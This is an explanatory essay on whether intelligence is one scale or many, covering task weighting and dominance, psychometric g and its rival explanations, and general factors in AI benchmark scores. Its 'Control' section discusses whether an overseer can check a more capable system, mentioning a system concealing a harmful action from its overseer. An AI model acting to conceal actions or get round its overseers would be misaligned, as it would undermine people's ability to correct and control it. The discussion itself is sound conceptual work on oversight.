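# Is intelligence one dimension or many, and can a less capable party control a more capable one?

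## What would it mean for intelligence to be one dimension?

In philosophy, psychology and computer science, "intelligence" mostly means something like the ability to use information to reach goals in an environment. People commonly speak of it as a quantity, ranking a chimpanzee above a mouse and a person above a chimpanzee. Some expect a computer to rank above all three soon.

Two views of that ordering recur in the literature, often unstated. The *one-dimensional view* is that a single scale orders agents (people, animals, machines, organisations) from less to more intelligent, at least roughly, and that an agent's place on it predicts how well it does on most tasks. The *task-specific view* is that there are many separate abilities, and that any way of combining them into one rank is arbitrary. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence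 and Their Implications on AI Research* that a similar split runs through AI research, with realism at one end and pluralism at the other. Their realism is stronger than the one-dimensional view because it holds that one universal computational process constitutes intelligence in every system. A person can doubt that and still think that a single number ranks agents well enough to be useful. Researchers can also hold mixed positions, such as believing in one underlying process but testing systems domain by domain because they lack a workable universal test.

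The disagreement matters in practice because people who worry about advanced AI ask whether humans could keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and in doing so they assume that "more intelligent" refers to a single property.

### Profiles, weights and dominance

A *task* is any kind of problem on which an agent's performance can be scored. An agent's *ability profile* lists its level on each kind of task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) draws up such profiles for language models, the programs behind chatbots, and illustrates their use with an invented example. A system has levels (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities, and a problem demands levels (0, 4, 1, 0). The prediction is that the system will fail, because its level on the second ability is 2 and the problem requires 4. Comparing only the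 averages would have predicted success, because the system's average level is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

Ranking two agents runs into the same trouble. Suppose three agents attempt three tasks, with scores out of 10:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
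| C | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

A scores higher than B if all the tasks have equal weight. If the second task counts three times as much as each of the others, B scores higher by one point.

C ranks first under any positive weights because it leads on all three tasks, beating A by 1, 4 and 1 points and B by 4, 1 and 2. C *dominates* A and B, meaning it is at least as good at every task and better at some. Neither A nor B dominates the other. A's differences from B are +3, −3 and +1, so with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, A ranks above B exactly when 3w₁ + w₃ is greater than 3w₂. In general, the ranking of two agents with different profiles depends on the weights unless one dominates the other. If neither does, each leads on some task, and putting nearly all the weight on that task ranks that agent higher.

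Even if every task counts equally, somebody still has to decide what counts as one task. Suppose the second task is divided into three narrower ones, and the agents score the same on each as they did on the original. Weighting the resulting five tasks equally is the same as weighting the original three by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so A now loses instead of winning, although the agents' abilities haven't changed. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) rest much of their case against a single scale on this kind of freedom in choosing tasks and weights. They argue that if a "Model X", with its own list of tasks and weights, gives an intelligence level of 3.56, there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

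A weighted average also requires scores on different tasks to be in comparable units, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) point out in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*. It is hard to say why 7 points at navigation should equal 7 points at chess. Dominance doesn't require comparable units because it depends only on the order of the agents on each task, so stretching or squeezing any one scale doesn't change which agents dominate.

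Dominance does depend on the list of tasks. If we added a fourth task at which C is hopeless, C would no longer dominate anyone. Humans do not dominate bats on a list that includes echolocation, and hardly any agent would dominate another on an unrestricted list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which is close to dominance over a restricted list. Someone who holds the task-specific view can accept that such a superintelligence would outrank humans and dispute only the ranking of systems that fall short of it.

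*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on ten abilities drawn from psychological testing of humans, each weighted 10%. GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%, though newer models have since overtaken both. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so at this level of detail it dominates GPT-4, and no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead.

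The size of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 depends on how the abilities are weighted. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weighting is itself a strong claim, because it treats processing speed as worth as much as reasoning. Reynolds's illustrative weights, which range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed, put GPT-4 at about 30% and GPT-5 at about 64% on the same scores. It is odd that GPT-5's total is higher than under equal weighting, because Reynolds's main example of what equal weights get wrong is a system that cannot retain anything new. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, but its total rises because the alternative weights give storage only 7%.

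This test also cannot rank a machine above people. The maximum score represents the level of an educated adult, so an adult with full marks must match or beat GPT-5 in every area tested, even though Hendrycks and colleagues consider current systems far ahead of humans at some specific tasks.

A framework from Google DeepMind avoids combining abilities into a single total. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults on each of ten faculties. One pattern they describe is a score above the human median on all ten. They write that such a system can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but how many people the system matches on all ten depends on how abilities correlate in people. If each person ranked the same on every faculty, a system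 exactly at the median on all ten would match half of the people on all of them. If the ten scores were statistically independent, it would match only about one person in a thousand on all ten (a half multiplied by itself ten times gives 1/1024). The more strongly abilities correlate in a population, the more often one member will dominate another, and the less the choice of weights will matter.

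### Three meanings of "general"

Correlation of this kind is one of three things that people call "general" intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate about general intelligence has largely made no reference to how psychologists use the term. This has caused a good deal of confusion.

When a group of people take several mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*. Because *g* describes a population, it does not measure how general any one member is, a point that Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) stress in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. If three pupils score (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3) on tests marked out of 100, the tests correlate perfectly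 even though all three pupils do badly on every test. On his website, the psychologist Steven Pinker accepts *g* but calls the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless. He compares *g* to horsepower, a meaningful variable that does not explain how cars move.

Breadth, meaning competence over a wide range of tasks, is a property of a single agent and can be defined without reference to a population. Every agent fails once problems get hard enough, so such failures don't rule out breadth. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo give the example of a pocket calculator, which counts as general at multiplication even though it fails when numbers have too many digits for it. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not count as general.

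Hernández-Orallo and colleagues turn this idea into a measure. For each agent, they plot the share of problems it solves, ψ(h), against difficulty h. The area under the curve, Ψ, is the agent's capability. The agent's spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the integral of h·ψ(h), and its generality is 1/S. An agent that solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a spread of zero, and so the highest possible generality.

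Intelligence is most clearly one-dimensional in that limiting case. If two agents have step-shaped curves on the same scale of difficulty, the more capable one solves every problem the other solves, and one number per agent is enough to specify which problems it can solve.

In real agents, capability and generality don't always go together. In one experiment, 496 people attempted 23 maze puzzles of graded difficulty, and capability had almost no relation to generality across people (a correlation of 0.03). No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance in results, yet some individuals were very general, so individuals can be general even when the group shows no strong common factor. On puzzles that ask for missing letters in a series, two simple programs that work by arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the 48 human participants,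 because they solved some hard series of the type they suited and missed easy ones of other types.

The ability to learn new tasks is also separate. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of AGI partly by whether they concern what a system can already do or what it can learn to do. They prefer definitions based on learning, which they would measure by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. An infant can do very little but can learn a great deal. GPT-5 was nearly the reverse in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new memories. Its abilities were broad, but it could not lastingly add to them from experience.

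These distinctions help clarify a public dispute from December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta and is one of Goldfeder's co-authors, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, since humans are specialised creatures who, for instance, play chess badly compared with machines. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are extremely general, because a system with their kind of architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun's chess example is about performance and Hassabis's answer is about potential, so to some extent both can be right. Some disagreement remains, because Goldfeder and colleagues also deny the claim about learning, arguing that with finite memory and time people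 can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Whether AGI already exists depends partly on the same choice. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, whose argument Erika Johnson summarises, conclude that current language models have AGI. They define it as breadth together with real depth in each domain, and don't require perfection or mastery of every task. Hendrycks and colleagues, who count the storage of new memories as a tenth of general intelligence, did not classify GPT-5 as AGI.

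### Control

An *overseer* is a party, human or machine, that tries to check or constrain another. It has *control* if it can prevent, correct or stop what the other party does, even when that party wants otherwise. An assistant's willing obedience to its employer is little evidence of control, because it doesn't show what would happen if the assistant wanted something else. LeCun holds that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He may be right, but that affects how often an overseer would need to use its control, not whether the control would work.

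Whether an overseer has control depends on how it compares with the system it oversees at particular tasks. These plausibly include spotting a harmful action in time, for the overseer, and concealing one, for the system. If ability is one quantity, a system that is ahead overall is also ahead at these tasks, which is a premise of the familiar argument that general superiority brings control. If there are many abilities, a system that is ahead overall may still be behind at the tasks that control depends on. In the table above, A leads B when the tasks are weighted equally, but if control depended only on the second task, B would have the advantage, 7 to 4.

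With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, B is more intelligent overall, but if control depended on the first task, A would still have the advantage, 9 to 6. An overseer who accepts the task-specific view therefore has no reason to be reassured by being ahead overall or worried by being behind. Neither A nor B has an advantage over C on any task.

Oldenburg and colleagues find that researchers divide in a similar way over risk. Realists tend to see superintelligence as the main danger and look for universal methods of keeping AI systems aligned with human purposes, while pluralists expect different dangers in different domains and want safeguards fitted to each.

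A single number might also predict most skills well and a few badly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each AI model one capability number, which predicts test scores well on the whole, although a model that is ahead in coding may be behind at combining text with images. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) finds that AI systems have broadly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses at different overall levels. Language is among their strongest abilities, and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, is among their weakest. Systems like these can almost be ranked against each other on one dimension. Human infants acquire object permanence well before they can talk, so humans probably have a different pattern, and one dimension might not be enough to rank an AI system against a person.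 A human's chances of overseeing an AI system successfully might then be quite different from those of another AI overseeing the same system.

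## Why do people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others?

The best evidence for ranking agents on a single scale comes from tests of people, and it is more than a century old. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how well schoolchildren did in class with how well they could tell apart similar tones, weights and shades. At a preparatory school for boys he obtained six measures, and every pair of them correlated positively. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means no such relation.)

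| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Musical ability | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Oddly, musical ability correlated more strongly with classics than with pitch discrimination. Spearman proposed that every measure depends to a different degree on one common ability, and otherwise on something specific to that measure. If classics correlates with the common ability at *a* and French at *b*, they should correlate with each other at *a* × *b*. The columns of the table should then be multiples of one another, and they roughly are. Spearman attributed the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and the possibility of a group turned out to matter.

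His data were thin. The correlations with pitch came from 22 boys who took music lessons. For 24 children at a village school, his correction for measurement error put the correlation between intelligence and sensory discrimination slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. But the basic pattern, which psychologists call the *positive manifold*, has held up. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, count hundreds of studies that found it and call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

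### Extracting a factor

One way to summarise a table of correlations is to find the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Suppose that four tests, each scaled to have a variance of 1, all correlate with one another at 0.5. The tests are interchangeable, so the weights are equal. Multiplying the correlation matrix by the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 in every position. This makes the vector 2.5 times as long without changing its direction, so 2.5 is its *eigenvalue*. The total variance is 4, 1 for each test, so the first component captures 2.5/4, or 62.5%. The other three components have eigenvalues of 0.5 and capture 12.5% each.

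If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. With correlations of 0.5, that share is 55% for ten tests and just over 50% for a very long battery. Spearman's six measures have a first eigenvalue of about 4.1, or 68% of the variance. The usual share for intelligence tests is 40–60%, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

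Psychologists often prefer factor analysis, which models only the variance that tests share. In the example with four tests, a single factor, called *g*, correlates with each test at √0.5, or about 0.71. This factor reproduces all the correlations between the tests and accounts for 50% of their total variance.

The general factor, *g*, summarizes the correlations between tests but doesn't explain them. Kovacs and Conway point out that when all the correlations in a table are positive, it is mathematically guaranteed that a general factor can be extracted from them and that every test will correlate positively with it. Finding *g* therefore doesn't show whether anything in the mind or brain corresponds to it.

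### The same correlations without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point with dice. If you throw some dice, note the total, then rethrow half of them and total all the dice again, the two totals will correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions because they share half their dice. More generally, the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by √(*m* × *n*), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of dice in the two throws.

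Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, built ten imaginary tests out of 145 dice. One hundred and nine dice counted towards one test only and 36 counted towards several, but none counted towards more than five. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce scores for 36 imaginary boys. Spearman's criterion was supposed to be near 1 only if a general factor was at work. The dice gave an average of 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller factors, but he did not conclude that general ability was a fiction.

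Spearman objected that Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand. Later versions of the theory, such as the one in the textbook chapter *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, leave them to chance. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, so they will correlate at about 25/√(50 × 50) = 0.5. Four such tests give the same matrix as before, with the same eigenvalue of 2.5. All four tests will share about six processes, but the correlations don't depend on there being any processes common to all the tests. With ten tests, there will usually be none (the expected number is 100/1024, or about 0.1), and the tests will still correlate at about 0.5.

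*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), a recent defence of Spearman, objects that a process which can help on any test is already a piece of general ability. This is partly right. A person's total over all 100 processes correlates with each test at 50/√(50 × 100), or 0.71, the same as the loading in the factor model, so the total predicts scores as well as *g* does. But because the total is a sum, two people can have the same total and be strong in quite different processes, and losing ten processes would harm some tests more than others.

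The dispute is about what *g* is, and correlations can't settle it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two possibilities. *g* could be something that causes people's scores on different tests, just as temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers and so makes them agree. Or it could be a summary of those scores, like an economic index, which summarises many figures but does not cause any company to prosper.

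### Rival explanations

If *g* is like temperature, some property of the brain should account for it, and changing that property should change performance on all kinds of test. Spearman suggested that this property was mental energy, and the American psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested the speed of mental operations. Researchers have had little success in finding such a property. One of the more promising candidates is the integrity of white matter, the brain's wiring, but according to Kovacs and Conway it explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*.

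Some versions of this account have trouble explaining the effects of brain damage. Damage can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, or do the reverse, which should not happen if a person uses the same ability for both. This objection doesn't apply to Jensen's version. He held that *g* is a factor, which can be discovered only by observing several people, and not a mental process, which could be discovered by observing one. If people differ in some property that affects the whole brain, such as speed, their scores on different tests will correlate even though a local injury can destroy a single skill.

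The rise in test scores over the twentieth century is another difficulty for the idea of a general cause. People gained as much as 15 IQ points in a generation on tests of abstract reasoning, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. If a general cause had improved, both should have risen substantially. Defenders of *g* reply that the gains were in specific abilities. That may be right, but then average scores on one of the best single measures of *g* can rise a long way without *g* rising.

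**Mutualism.** Another possibility is that abilities begin unrelated and help one another to grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), model this with an equation from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

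Here xᵢ is a person's level on ability *i*, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, meaning the ability has reached its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

In the main simulation, 1,000 people each had 16 abilities with unrelated limits, and every M was 0.05. Solving the equations shows that each ability ends up proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. All of a person's abilities share that sum, so they correlate, and the calculated correlation is 0.51. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them. When the researchers set M to zero, the correlations vanished. When they kept M at zero but made the limits correlate at 0.5, as a common cause would, the results looked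 almost the same as under mutualism.

The two accounts make different predictions about development. Under mutualism, people with larger vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning, and people who reason better should later gain more in vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. It found both effects, and a mutualism model fitted the data better than a *g* model. This is good evidence, but it is observational and covers a short interval. An experiment that trained vocabulary and looked for gains in reasoning would be more convincing. Skills often transfer only weakly from one area to another. Mutualism requires links between abilities, though they can be weak.

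Critics have also argued that *g* is stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism predicts that the correlations build up through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan dispute that *g* is stable from that age. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) concludes that looking for *g* in genes or the brain is pointless if mutualism is correct.

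In their **process overlap** theory, Kovacs and Conway revive Thomson's idea but name the processes. They argue that most tests draw on executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and resisting distraction, and on processes specific to verbal, spatial or other material. No single process is used in every test, but the executive ones are used most often. Executive processes are also a bottleneck, because skill with the material can't make up for a lapse of attention.

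Suppose a person has a 90% chance of getting the spatial part of a spatial problem right and a 60% chance of getting the verbal part of a verbal problem right. Each problem also has an executive part, and the person must get both parts right to solve it. If their chance on the executive part is 30%, they solve 27% of the spatial problems and 18% of the verbal ones. If it is 95%, they solve about 86% and 57%. The same gap between specific skills therefore affects scores much less when the person is weak on the executive part. So the theory correctly predicts that tests correlate more strongly in less able groups.

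The theory also predicts that *g* should correlate most strongly with tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material, which depend heavily on executive processes. In a review of 14 studies, the factor for such reasoning correlated with *g* at 0.93 or more, and in the study with the most statistical power the two were identical. Kovacs and Conway knew these facts when they devised the theory, so a successful new prediction would be stronger evidence for it. Conway and colleagues admit that the original version treated the executive system as a black box.

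Defenders of *g* can fairly say that a small set of executive processes, used in almost every mental task, is close to what they had in mind. One published reply to Kovacs and Conway is titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016).

The **Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy** is the usual classification of human abilities, and the ten abilities on which Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 come from it. Narrow skills are at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning, acquired knowledge, visual-spatial ability and speed are in the middle, and *g* is at the top. The model predicts that two vocabulary tests will correlate more strongly with each other than with a test of mental rotation. Conway and colleagues insist that it is a model of correlations and not a psychological theory, and it is compatible with any of the causes above.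 When van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues simulated abilities that strengthened others in their own group more than those outside it, the scores also formed a hierarchy. Researchers can also leave out the top level and let the broad abilities correlate, and the model will usually still fit the data.

### The case for *g*

Although the cause of *g* is in doubt, *g* does not just reflect psychologists' choice of tests. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) analysed the results of 436 adults, mostly twins who grew up apart and their relatives and spouses, on three sets of tests by different designers. The sets contained 14, 17 and 11 tests and reflected different ideas of what intelligence includes. Johnson and colleagues extracted a general factor from each set, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

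*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the exercise with 500 Dutch seamen and five sets of tests, including many of perception and dexterity. Nearly all the correlations were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, involved a set of only four very similar puzzles, so the tests in a set need some variety.

Among people, overall rankings hardly depend on which broad set of mental tests one uses. This is a serious answer to the complaint that any such ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of tasks and weights. Part of the reason is mathematical. When all the scores correlate positively, any two sums with positive weights agree more closely as the number of tests grows. Thomson's random overlaps would also give matching factors for this reason, so the result doesn't favour a common cause.

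Even with a strong general factor, in most pairs of people each person is better at something. Suppose two people picked at random take four tests that correlate with each other at 0.5. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that one person beats the other on all four is 2/5, compared with 1/8 if the tests were unrelated. For ten tests the chance is 2/11, compared with about 1 in 500.

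The other main argument for *g* is that it predicts outcomes outside the testing room. Conway and colleagues list school achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life. A combination of tests predicts these better than any single test does. If a new task correlates at 0.5 with each of our four tests, it will correlate at 0.63 with their average, because the peculiarities of the separate tests partly cancel out. That holds whatever makes the tests correlate, so an employer who uses *g* to select staff doesn't need to know what *g* is. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) accepts that *g* stands at the top of the hierarchy but reports that specific abilities also improve long-term forecasts of how people's lives turn out.

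### Separate intelligences

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, a well-known defender of the task-specific view, proposed in 1938 that people have a set of primary mental abilities that are independent of one another. He was right that tests form clusters that Spearman's single factor can't explain, but the clusters turned out to correlate, so the abilities aren't independent. In the two larger sets in Johnson and colleagues' data, the correlations between clusters ranged from 0.26, between memory and reasoning about figures, to 0.88, between numerical reasoning and perceptual fluency.

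Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences is open to the same objection. His list includes linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial and musical intelligence. Tests of language, number and space correlate with one another in ordinary test batteries. Musical ability seems a better candidate for a separate talent, but in Spearman's table it had correlations of 0.51 to 0.63 with the four school subjects, although the best musician in the school was far from the top of the class. These figures are consistent with Gardner's theory if it claims only that people have distinct talents worth recognising, but if it claims that the talents are statistically independent, it is wrong about these four. Standard tests provide less evidence about the social and bodily intelligences that he also lists.

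Robert Sternberg complains that tests reward analysis and neglect creative and practical ability. Spearman had studied something like practical ability by asking the oldest girl at the village school to rank the other children for "sharpness and common sense out of school", and he checked her list against another child's. Such rankings correlated at about 0.55 with the teacher's ranking for cleverness. I would not rely on that number, because there were so few children and the judges probably knew who did well in class. One of the sets of tests that Johnson and colleagues used includes a creative task, thinking up novel uses for objects, and that set's general factor was still the same as the others'. Practical and creative ability may well deserve more attention, but this evidence gives no reason to think that they are unrelated to other mental abilities.

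A modular account of the mind, on which separate mechanisms handle language, space and so on, is easier to reconcile with the positive manifold. Separate mechanisms can vary together across people, just as people with long arms tend to have long legs, even though an injury to one limb spares the other. The positive manifold is evidence against the idea that *differences* in ability are independent, but not against distinct mechanisms, and the evidence from brain damage suggests that many mechanisms are distinct.

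### Other animals

Researchers have looked for a similar factor in animals by giving many members of one species a series of tasks. A 2017 review by Burkart and colleagues covers much of this work, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes the results across species as generally positive. In mice, scores on five learning tasks all correlated positively with one another, and the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance, much as in people. Most of the bird species tested gave similar results, but song sparrows' scores needed two factors, and some tasks did not load on the first.

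Critics mainly worry that animal test batteries are small and narrow. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, notes that a different combination of tasks can give a different estimate of *g*. Tasks may also correlate because they all involve learning to associate a cue with a reward, in which case the factor would reflect one widely used skill. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* finds a common factor in dogs but describes it as only a statistical construct until further work validates it. Even if several species have a common factor, its cause may differ between them. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the suggestion that associative learning matters more in other animals, whereas humans are more likely to look for rules.

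Studies showing that mice differ from one another along one main dimension, and that people do too, don't establish that the dimension is the same, because they use different tests and different populations. Other studies compare species directly, but *General Intelligence in Another Primate* warns that when abilities correlate across primate species, it is unclear whether they depend on shared mechanisms or the correlation is spurious.

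### Comparing different kinds of mind

Likewise, human *g* does not by itself justify ranking people against other kinds of mind. It describes a population, so, as Kovacs and Conway remark, it would not apply to the last survivor of a meteor strike. Even among people, *g* explains less of the variance in test scores in more able groups than in less able ones, and less in recent generations than in earlier ones.

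We can give human tests to another kind of mind and average its scores. Suppose it scores 4, 2, −2 and −2 on the four tests from before, on a scale where people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0.5, which would make it slightly more intelligent than the typical person. Among people with that average, about 19 in 20 score between −0.7 and 1.7 on any given test, so the average is a fair guide to what they can do. All four of this mind's scores fall outside that range. The average summarizes people well because of how their abilities vary together, and we would need separate evidence that the other mind's abilities follow the same pattern. We would need that evidence for AI systems too, even if their benchmark scores correlate across models.

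## Do AI models show a general factor too?

AI models' scores correlate across benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Researchers study these correlations using the methods of psychologists, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, and extract factors or principal components.

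Even random numbers produce components, and in a small table the largest one can look meaningful. Most researchers therefore run a *parallel analysis*. They repeatedly shuffle each column separately, or fill a table of the same size with random numbers, and compute the eigenvalues each time. They keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of those in the same position from the random tables.

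### Three factors or one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 models, released between 2020 and early 2023, on 27 tasks. They concluded that the models had three distinct abilities, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). These three factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The fit was weak, as they acknowledged, and 29 models is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

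The three-factor result conflicts with a general factor less than it seems to. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so the first principal component must capture at least about 58% of the variance. The three factors correlated with one another, at 0.22, 0.43 and 0.51. Factor analysts usually *rotate* their factors, dividing the variance so that each test belongs mainly to one factor. This makes the factors easier to name, but it also spreads variance across them that would otherwise belong to one large component. The same scores can therefore be described as three related abilities or as one main dimension with some smaller ones.

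In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, they found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, but thought it was closer to acquired achievement than to intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, compared with the usual 40–60% in people. Every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

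General factors also appear within narrower fields. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models on creativity in six domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for each model's score on letter-string analogies, their measure of reasoning. But one reasoning test is only a rough measure of general capability, so the creativity factor may still be mostly the general factor.

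Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, studied 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by specialists in many subjects. A question's subject explained only 3.5% of the main differences in which models got it right. They also report that a single factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variance, but they calculated that figure from a statistical model that assumes a single factor, so it isn't evidence for one.

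Popular benchmarks may correlate partly because they resemble one another. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that neuropsychologists use. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, picture puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, though it's probably lower than the correlations between the standard benchmarks.

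### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, turns the general factor into a published score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the model behind it:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b controls how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁶), or 83%. GPT-5's estimated capability was 2.65, which gives a predicted score of 93%.

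Fitting all the benchmarks together allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The data included 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index later grew to 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI also publishes separate versions for software engineering and mathematics. Epoch AI converts each index value back into an expected score on each benchmark to show what the value means in practice.

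The researchers grant that no single number really captures what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. The capability estimates also predicted models' "time horizons", meaning how long a human takes to do the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. They explained 85% of the variance in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%. As in people, a combination of tests predicts better than a single test.

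Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to AI models' benchmark scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and its weights on the main benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar. The second component was of borderline significance in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the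 name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

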